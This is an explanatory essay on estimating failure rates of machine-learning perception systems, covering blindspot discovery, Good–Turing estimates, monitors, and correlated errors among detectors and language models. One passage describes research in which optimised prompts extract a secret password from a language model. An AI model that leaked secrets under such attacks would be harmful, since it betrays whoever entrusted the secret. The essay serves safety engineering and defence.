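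Even the best program missed half of the planted blindspots in photographs, even though each network had at most three. All the programs found a smaller share when a network had more blindspots, and most did worse on the more specific blindspots, which are also rarer. A network for a car presumably has far more than three weaknesses, and its developers are least likely to have already noticed the rare ones. Many of the programs' failures came from merging two blindspots into one group. Plumb and colleagues caution that weaknesses planted by mislabelling may differ from those that arise naturally.

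An incomplete list of failure modes can do harm. Plumb and colleagues cite experiments in which fixing one blindspot often made a network worse on others, so a team that knows of only one may fix it and unknowingly worsen others.

The programs also work only with the images they receive. If the test images include no wheelchair users at dusk, no clustering method will reveal that the network misses them.

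### What counts as one failure mode

Researchers have since produced more of these search programs and larger tests. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reran SpotCheck with a new program. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses 886 set-ups whose weaknesses come from misleading correlations, rare images or wrong labels, and reports that its program outperforms earlier ones.

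*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses Precision@10, a common score in this area. For each known weakness, it counts how many of the ten highest-ranked images in the best-matching group belong to that weakness. This measures whether a program can point developers to a known problem, but it doesn't measure false alarms. A program that returned three good groups and 17 meaningless ones could still get a perfect score.

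One reason researchers don't simply count the weaknesses found is that, as *GH-ESD* (2025) explains, weaknesses can be described at different levels of detail. The groups a program finds may therefore split a true weakness or merge several, so the share found depends on the rule for matching groups to true weaknesses. Potts and colleagues had the same difficulty when a single risk on one group's list, "patient is unaware of invite", matched two on the other group's list.

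*HiBug2* (2025) tested whether such groups are separate problems. It describes each group by a combination of tags, such as white objects in a sitting pose. After the researchers repaired the network's performance on one group, accuracy also improved on groups that shared some of the same tags. They conclude that the groups aren't separate bugs, even though their descriptions differ.

Engineers cannot say how many failure modes a network has until they decide what counts as one. A sensible rule would be to treat two failures as the same mode if the same repair removes both. Applying this rule takes more work than comparing descriptions, because someone has to make the repair and test the network again, but it produces a list in which each failure mode requires a different repair.

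### Estimating the share of unlisted failures

Once engineers have a rule for sorting failures into modes, they can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the probability that the next failure will fit none of the modes on their list. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method from their wartime codebreaking.

Suppose a team has recorded 500 failures of a network and sorted them into 40 modes, 12 of which have occurred only once. Take each failure out of the record in turn, and ask whether the other 499 include its mode. The answer is no for exactly 12 of them. In that sense, 12 of the 500 failures were surprises, so the chance that the next failure will be a surprise is about

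P(new mode) ≈ n₁/N = 12/500 = 2.4%

where n₁ is the number of modes seen once and N is the number of failures. If the network fails once in every 100 uses, unlisted modes occur about 0.01 × 0.024 = 0.00024 times per use.

An analyst can put that figure into a fault tree as a basic event called "unlisted failure". NASA based a similar allowance for an amplifier's leftover failure modes on long experience, but the Good–Turing rule requires only the network's own failure record. If one use were one taxi operation, unlisted modes alone would exceed Pai's target of 0.0002 for the sign detector.

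An estimate based on so few modes is rough. If another six modes had each occurred exactly twice, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 percentage points, so the true share could be from 0.5% to 4.3%.

The answer also depends on how finely the team sorts the failures. If it uses only the three modes missing, wrong and mistimed, all three will soon have occurred more than once, so n₁ is 0 and the estimated chance of a new mode is zero. That list is complete but gives an engineer very little information. If the team instead describes each failure in full, down to the weather and the colour of the pedestrian's coat, every failure is unique, so n₁ is 500, the estimated chance of a new mode is 100%, and the list can never be complete. A list sorted by repair lies between these extremes, and the rule estimates how far it is from complete.

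The rule assumes that the recorded failures and the next one are independent draws from the same source, which can go wrong in several ways:

- Failures come in bursts. If snow covers the camera once and the detector misses a truck in 30 successive images, the record shows 30 failures of a mode that has really occurred once. This makes n₁ too small and the list look too complete. Counting journeys instead of images mostly fixes the problem.
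- Nobody records silent failures. A mode that never triggers a complaint or a fault code can be common and still have no entry.
- Developers repair the network. The old record then describes failures of a version that is no longer in use.
- An attacker looks for new weaknesses on purpose, so the attacker's choices are not random draws from past failures.
- The car moves to a new city or the season changes, and the mix of failures changes with it.

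The rule also gives every failure the same weight. The unlisted 2.4% might be harmless, or might include most of the fatal ones. A team could apply the rule to severe failures alone, but would then have a much smaller sample.

A stricter check is to freeze the list and see whether new failures fit it. If the next 500 failures all do, the team can say with 95% confidence that unlisted modes make up less than about 3/500, or 0.6%, of failures. At one failure per 100 uses, that is less than about 0.00006 unlisted failures per use, which might be good enough for a system that only warns a pilot. For a safety target of one in a billion uses, the team would need about three billion uses without an unlisted failure. Sampling can therefore support a claim of completeness where failure does limited harm, but hardly where it would be catastrophic.

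### Modes that the test data do not contain

Developers want to know about the worst failures before release, when they have only a modest set of test inputs. They can extrapolate by scoring how badly the network handled each input, even if nothing went seriously wrong, and seeing how quickly the high scores thin out. Suppose 1 input in 100 scores above 2, and 1 in 1,000 scores above 3. If the pattern continues, 1 in 10,000 will score above 4. In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a version of this method that fits a line to the ten highest scores.

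*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyzes when such forecasts go wrong. The forecast is typically too high, which is the safer direction. It can be too low when the network has a rare, separate way of failing that is absent from the test data. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary inputs, so the line contains no information about the inputs that cause the rare failure.

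In one of two constructed examples, a small program moves through a grid towards a goal while avoiding traps. Most grids have no traps, but about 1.5 in 1,000 are full of them. The small test set contained 0.15 trap-filled grids on average, so about 86% of test sets would contain none. The larger set representing real use contained about three on average, so about 95% of such sets would contain at least one.

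In the other example, a language model must keep a password secret. Most prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but a few contain text that a search program optimised to make the model leak it. In an illustrative run, the forecast for the worst prompt comes to a 35% chance of a leak, while the actual chance was 93%.

To address this, they train the model further so that its failures become easier to forecast. They randomly split a pool of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "use" part, forecast failures in the use part from results on the test part, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. At first this often made models predictable by making them worse, since a forecast that is too high becomes accurate if the model fails more. They therefore blocked adjustments that would raise the risk on any input.

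In the password game, the new method cut the squared error of the worst-case forecast by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly not to leak the password cut it by a factor of less than 20, though both methods made leaks equally rare. In the grid, the two methods cut the error about equally, by factors of 14 and 15. After a simple statistical correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for direct training.

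This improves on hoping that the test set contains every failure mode, but it doesn't make a list of failure modes complete. The training pool included trap-filled grids and optimised prompts, and the final test used new passwords with types of attack the model had already seen. To use the method, a developer needs examples of the rare mode or something like it, so the forecast doesn't cover modes that nobody has thought of or recorded. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge that their rare modes were artificial and their models small, and they leave naturally occurring rare modes to later work.

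Another approach is to generate the missing cases. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues argue in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) that expert methods such as fault trees and HAZOP can't cover every way a learned component might contribute to a hazard. Their program searches a driving simulator instead. It keeps one collection of driving scenarios and another of possible network behaviors, such as failing to report a vehicle. It combines entries from the two, simulates the combinations, and keeps and varies those that come closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. The program found significantly more distinct stretches of that boundary than random search did.

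An analyst can use such a search to find dangerous combinations that would never come up in a meeting. But the search can only combine what the simulator contains, so it will never test a person pushing a bicycle across the road if the simulator doesn't include one.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when an Uber test car hit her. Molloy and McDermid note that misclassification was one of the factors in the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. The board's investigators also found that the software was designed without any allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

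A table of wrong outputs would have covered the software's changing label for Herzberg but not the missing case of a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, because the gap was in what the designers thought the software had to handle. A list of road situations could have revealed the gap, but only if somebody had included that case.

Every driver has seen people do this. Like the omitted doses, it was familiar but missing from the analysis. These cases suggest that engineers should distinguish familiar omissions from situations that nobody has met or imagined. They can find many familiar omissions with little effort by having a second team work independently and by checking the list against accident reports. For the other situations, they have only indirect methods such as the Good–Turing estimate, and these don't work until the network has begun to fail.

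### What would settle the question

A direct test would start before a network's release. Several teams would independently list causes of failure for the same network, while another team would write only a short table of wrong outputs, with a safeguard for each. All the teams would then freeze their lists. For the next year, people with no stake in the result would match every recorded failure to a listed cause or mark it as unlisted. They would also have to check a random sample of ordinary operation by hand, to catch failures that produced no alarm.

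The results would show what share of failures fell outside each list and outside all the lists combined. The researchers could also calculate a Good–Turing estimate from the first six months and compare it with the number of new modes in the next six months. If the two were close, engineers could use such estimates with some confidence for similar networks under stable conditions.

The most informative result would be how many failures with unlisted causes the safeguards in the short table caught. If they caught nearly all of them, a complete list of causes would matter much less, and engineers could use the list mainly to improve the network. If they missed many, the short table's completeness would have little practical value, and the safety case would depend on whether the rate of such failures was below the target.

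## Whether the probabilities survive changed conditions and shared causes

A team that measures a failure rate below the target still has to show that the rate will hold in use. Suppose a network fails on 0.1% of clear scenes and 5% of snowy ones. If snow makes up 2% of scenes, the overall failure rate is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.00198

or about 0.2%. If snow makes up 20% of scenes, the rate is

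0.80 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0108

or about 1.1%. The network is the same in both cases, but it fails more than five times as often.

Supporters of failure probabilities can answer that the team should keep the two rates separate and recalculate the total from local weather records. The team can also set a target for the total and calculate the largest share of snow scenes that would meet it. For a target of 0.5%, that share is about 8%.

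The answer no longer holds if the 5% itself changes. "Snowy" covers both a light flurry and a blizzard, and if nobody has tested the network in a blizzard, the team can't use weather records to work out how often it fails in one.

### Runways in fog and tanks in snow

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much a network's error rate changes when its input images are degraded. They trained the network to find the runway in images taken during landing, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It made an error on 20.2% of them, under a strict rule for how closely the predicted box had to match the true one. They then used software to degrade the same images in five ways, at three strengths. The table gives the share of images with an error.

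| Disturbance | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24.2% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| Frosted blur | 27.2% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Excess brightness | 28.1% | 45.1% | 60.5% |
| Camera out of focus | 24.6% | 42.1% | 61.6% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 60.0% | 81.6% |

Fog, which many analysts would list first, did the least harm at every strength, and random noise, which a defective camera can produce, did the most. The runways and disturbances were artificial, so these figures don't predict error rates on a real approach. But the differences are a reason not to use a single rate for "bad images" in a fault tree.

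Reports about Project Maven, the US military's software for finding targets in images, describe a similar drop in accuracy outside the laboratory. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The report gives no figure for soldiers in snow, so part of the drop may be because tanks in snow are harder for anyone to identify. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, mentions models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Maven's accuracy may have changed between these measurements and the first half of 2026, when, according to Lawfare, US forces reportedly used its software in two operations.

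An army's enemy can also choose the conditions, a problem that weather records can't solve. If the network in the snow calculation had to find tanks, and the enemy moved them only when it snowed, the network would fail 5% of the time however rare snow was. An opponent who knows the network's weaknesses can make the worst available input the most likely one, so an estimate of Pai's sum from past inputs no longer predicts the failure rate. If one pattern of paint always hides a tank from the network, the failure rate for tanks painted that way is 100%.

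*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone painting black lines on a road so that a network takes them for lane markings. Nobody can measure a stable frequency for such attacks, because the frequency changes as attackers learn more. An engineer can still use the failure rate in the worst condition as a cautious figure, but only for conditions the team has thought of and tested.

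### Confidence as an alarm

A higher failure rate does less harm if the car detects its failures and slows down. For a corroded connector, the FMEA's detection rating is easy to justify because the fault code comes from a separate circuit that works even when the camera doesn't. The easiest alarm to add to a network uses the network's own confidence score, with a rule such as "slow down if confidence falls below 80%". But if the network classifies a pedestrian as a traffic cone with 99% confidence, the alarm does not trigger, because the same fault has caused the error and disabled the check.

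An average detection rate can hide this. Suppose the alarm catches 90% of the network's errors in clear weather but only 20% in snow, where the network is often confidently wrong (both figures are invented). With 2% snow, the probability of an undetected error is

0.98 × 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 0.0009

An analyst who tested the alarm only in clear weather would multiply the overall error rate of 0.00198 by 0.1 and get 0.0002, which is less than a quarter of the true figure.

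A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a reason to expect high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. It applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input. For almost every input, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The only condition is that no two classes' scores depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region.

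The proof relies on the input staying in one region once α is large enough. Each class's score then changes at a constant rate as α increases, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening. With two classes, confidence in the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the difference between the scores. If g grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, confidence rises from 73% at a distance of 2 to 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20, even as the input becomes less like anything in the training data.

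The theorem applies less directly to cameras. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that inputs such as images have a limited range, so confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. A snowy street is also much nearer to the training images than the theorem's distant inputs. Hein and colleagues therefore explain a tendency toward overconfidence, but don't prove that a network will be overconfident in snow. They also found a partial remedy for images by training the network to give low confidence on inputs far from the training data. This greatly reduced its confidence on those inputs without making it less accurate on ordinary images.

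### What recent monitors catch

A detector that misses a pedestrian may report nothing, leaving no confidence score to check. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) compares ways to notice such misses. The detector it tested finds road users with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In 15% of 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one object in the area ahead of the car.

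Each monitor's score is how often it rates a random frame with a miss as more suspicious than a random frame without one. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score got 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to give at least one of them a high confidence score.

The best monitor used statistics on the detector's internal values over four successive frames and scored 0.704. However, at the setting that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one. It would raise about 4,700 alarms on the test frames, and 18% of them would be real. Since 15% of all frames contain a miss, an alarm would only slightly raise the probability of one. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation,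 not as a safeguard to rely on alone.

Dario and colleagues tried three monitors on the runway detector. A position check rejects images taken when the aircraft is outside its specified range of positions and angles. An image check rejects images whose brightness, saturation or other simple properties are unusual compared with the training images. An internal check rejects detections whose internal values differ from those of correct detections in training.

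On the undisturbed images, the three monitors together rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of those with errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of those with errors. The error rate among the images that the monitors accepted was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

Of the three checks, the position check is the most discouraging for engineers who hope to keep failure rates stable by restricting the operating conditions. It rejected about a fifth of the images, but the network was right on 78% of the rejected images and 80% of those the check accepted, so the specified conditions did little to predict where this network fails.

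The results depended on how the images were disturbed. The internal check caught 20% of errors on the original images but only 6% under severe noise, when the network was wrong on four images out of five. The image check rejected every image with severe noise, which is safe but leaves the aircraft with no runway detector. Under medium frosted blur, the image check caught 16% of errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images to be used in safety-critical systems.

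No single detection rating for "runway missed" would be accurate for all these cases. An analyst would have to rate each cause separately, based on tests with that cause, which is a good reason to list causes in an FMEA.

Monitors might do better with information from outside the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor for people the detector misses, which uses both the detector's own signals and a foundation model, a large network trained for general purposes. The foundation model could reveal a miss when the detector's internal values look normal. But it is a learned component too, so its value as a check depends on how often it and the detector fail together.

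### Twelve images of the same sign

Errors can also coincide within one network. For the taxiing aircraft, the binomial formula gave a probability of about 0.00005 that the sign would go unconfirmed, assuming that misses in the 12 images were independent. Suppose instead that the misses have a correlation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (the network misses the sign in all the images or in none). The network still misses the sign in 10% of images overall, but if it misses the sign in one image, the probability that it also does so in a given other image of the same approach is 0.19 instead of 0.1.

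A beta-binomial model describes this situation. Each approach to a sign has its own miss rate, which applies to all 12 images but varies from one approach to the next, perhaps because of glare. The miss rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 8.1, chosen to give an average of 0.9/(0.9 + 8.1) = 0.1 and a correlation of 1/(0.9 + 8.1 + 1) = 0.1. On most approaches the miss rate is low, but on about three in 1,000 it is above one half. The probability of exactly i misses is

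C(12, i) · B(i + 0.9, 12 − i + 8.1) / B(0.9, 8.1)

where B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics. The aircraft fails to confirm the sign if there are seven or more misses.

| Misses in 12 images | Probability if independent | Probability if correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0000468 | 0.00506 |
| 8 | 0.0000032 | 0.00207 |
| 9 or more | 0.0000002 | 0.00101 |
| Sign not confirmed | 0.0000502 | 0.00814 |

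The failure probability rises about 160-fold, to about 40 times the target of 0.0002. With this correlation, the network would meet the target only if it missed the sign in at most about 0.9% of images, compared with 12.4% under the binomial formula.

The correlation of 0.1 is invented, and the real correlation between images taken a tenth of a second apart is probably higher. The team could at least find the problem easily by testing 1,000 separate approaches. They would expect about eight unconfirmed signs, whereas a detector that just met the target would average 0.2.

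### A cause that disables camera and radar

Shared causes have a similar effect on the car with a camera and a radar. The original fault tree gave a probability of 0.000011 per journey that an obstacle goes unreported. Now suppose that 10% of camera failures have a cause, such as heavy snow, that also disables the radar. This shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 and becomes a basic event of its own. It leaves 0.0009 for other camera failures and 0.0099 for other radar failures:

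- Shared cause: 0.0001
- Camera and radar fail separately: 0.0009 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.0000089
- Loss of power: 0.000001
- Top event: about 0.00011

The total is ten times the original figure, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the total. Halving the radar's separate failures would lower the total by only about 4%. The car no longer meets the target of 0.00002. To meet it, fewer than one in 100 camera failures could have a shared cause.

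The shared cause accounts for 10% of camera failures but only 1% of radar failures, because the radar fails ten times as often. The engineers would not see the problem in the radar's maintenance records, so they would have to compare the radar and camera records journey by journey.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for such cases. If two components fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have a correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

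p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The camera and radar failures in the example have a correlation of only about 0.03, but even a correlation this small matters because the failures are rare. The next table shows the formula's results for two components with the same failure probability and a correlation of 0.1.

| Failure probability of each | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if correlation is 0.1 | Ratio |
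|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 101 |

The stricter the target, the more assuming independence can understate the risk. If the shared conditions are known, an analyst can represent them in a causal Bayesian network, but its probabilities still have to come from measurements.

### How often separate networks err together

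Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors in object detection. They drove a car through a simulated town and ran up to five different detectors on the same camera images. They also tried one detector with up to five cameras mounted side by side. They counted missed objects, false detections and wrong classes as errors. The table shows the average share of objects on which every version was wrong.

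| Number of versions | Different detectors, one camera | One detector, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Adding a different detector helps, but much less than it would if the detectors' errors were independent. Even if each of the five detectors were wrong on 40% of objects, with independent errors all five would be wrong on the same object only about 1% of the time. The benefit also depends on which detectors are combined. Two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for the best pair of unrelated designs.

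Adding detectors also makes disagreements more frequent. All five were right on only 63% of objects, so a car that slowed down at every disagreement would slow down very often.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Combining accurate networks may therefore protect against errors less than their individual accuracy suggests.

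Kim and colleagues' 60% is the chance that two models agree, given that both are wrong. A fault tree also needs the chance that both are wrong, so the 60% can't be used as a common-cause probability. Random choice is also a low baseline for comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the 60% is directly relevant to a system that raises an alarm when two models disagree, since it would raise no alarm when both give the same wrong answer.

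Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether statements were true, and measured how often both models in a pair were wrong, comparing pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal values, mixing families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. They conclude that accuracy matters more than mixing families. That is reasonable at their error rates, but according to the formula, mixing families matters more when failures are rare. If each model erred once in 1,000 cases, cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would remove more than a quarter of the joint errors.

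Models that interpret images also share errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) examines tasks in which a model has to click on the right point in an image. Asking the same model again reproduced 64% to 83% of its errors, while a different model made the same error in 29% to 48% of cases. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models reached the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the relevant part of the image. A rule that accepts an answer when models confidently agree would have accepted those answers.

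Majority voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem of shared causes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Including weaker models must account for part of the vote's lower accuracy, but 15 independent models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

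Shared errors also occur in conventional software. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate programs from one specification, and the programs failed together more often than independence would predict. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this a robust result that experiments sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry have replicated.

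Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random tests. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than one test in a million. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two networks trained on similar images may likewise share weaknesses caused by gaps in those images.

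### Backups that don't learn

The ECSS handbook for spacecraft recommends that engineers avoid common-cause failures by not using one learned component to compensate for another.

The measurements support the concern behind this advice, but not a complete ban. In Nagao and Machida's test, a second detector halved the share of objects that every version got wrong, and in Ron and colleagues' experiment, three programs did better than one. A second network is worth having if it needs few extra resources and does not cause too many false alarms. Engineers should measure how often both networks fail on the same input and put that figure in the fault tree, because they can't justify multiplying the two failure probabilities.

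Supporters of fault trees reply that good designs don't depend on two similar networks. A radar doesn't need daylight, and a conventional program that calculates height from laser measurements has no training data that could contain gaps. ECSS's extra sensors for the lunar lander could include a camera alongside the laser, so a fault in one need not affect the other. With three measuring systems, the lander could use the two that agree.

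*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor that systematically compares the outputs of a car's lidar detector, camera detector and other modules. One version looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the conflicts between them. It requires no information about how any module works. In a driving simulator, the monitor detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident. The number of simultaneous faults it can identify depends on how much redundancy the car has. If the camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, there may be no conflict to detect.

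Using different sensors reduces some shared causes of failure more than others. Ferreira and colleagues say that backup sensors help with sensor faults, but not with familiar objects that have unfamiliar features, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images come from summer. If developers train a lidar network and a camera network on the same summer drives, neither network's training data includes winter coats.

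A backup that doesn't learn avoids this problem, but it can do only simple tasks. One that uses a laser can compare the distance to an obstacle with the braking distance, but it can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which slowing down may be enough. Ferreira and colleagues point out that stopping for every object would make the car much less useful. The reply is therefore weakest where safety depends on recognising what an object is, and designers often choose a network because they need it to do this.

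### A trial in a second climate

A trial could test whether the probabilities hold under both changed conditions and shared causes. Before release, the developers would publish the network's failure rate in each listed condition, the share of errors its monitor catches, and the probability that the camera and radar channels fail together. They would then freeze the network and run it in a region with a different climate. As in the trial of failure lists, independent reviewers would check a random sample by hand.

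To test the failure rates, the reviewers would recalculate the overall rate using the new region's weather and compare it with the failures they counted. Close agreement in several regions would be strong evidence that analysts can reuse failure probabilities in new regions by updating the mix of conditions. If the network failed far more often than predicted under the same conditions, the listed conditions would be too coarse, and the fault tree's figure would be valid only where the team had measured it.

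The trial would need many journeys to test for shared causes. In the camera and radar example, independent failures would disable both channels about once in 100,000 journeys, and the shared cause would raise this to about 11 times in 100,000. With a fleet of 1,000 cars that each made one journey a day, reviewers could distinguish these rates in 100 days, provided they had another way to find the journeys on which both channels failed, such as an extra sensor fitted for the trial. Testing a target of one failure in a billion journeys would take the same fleet thousands of years, so engineers would have to argue from the physics of the sensors that no shared cause could disable both.
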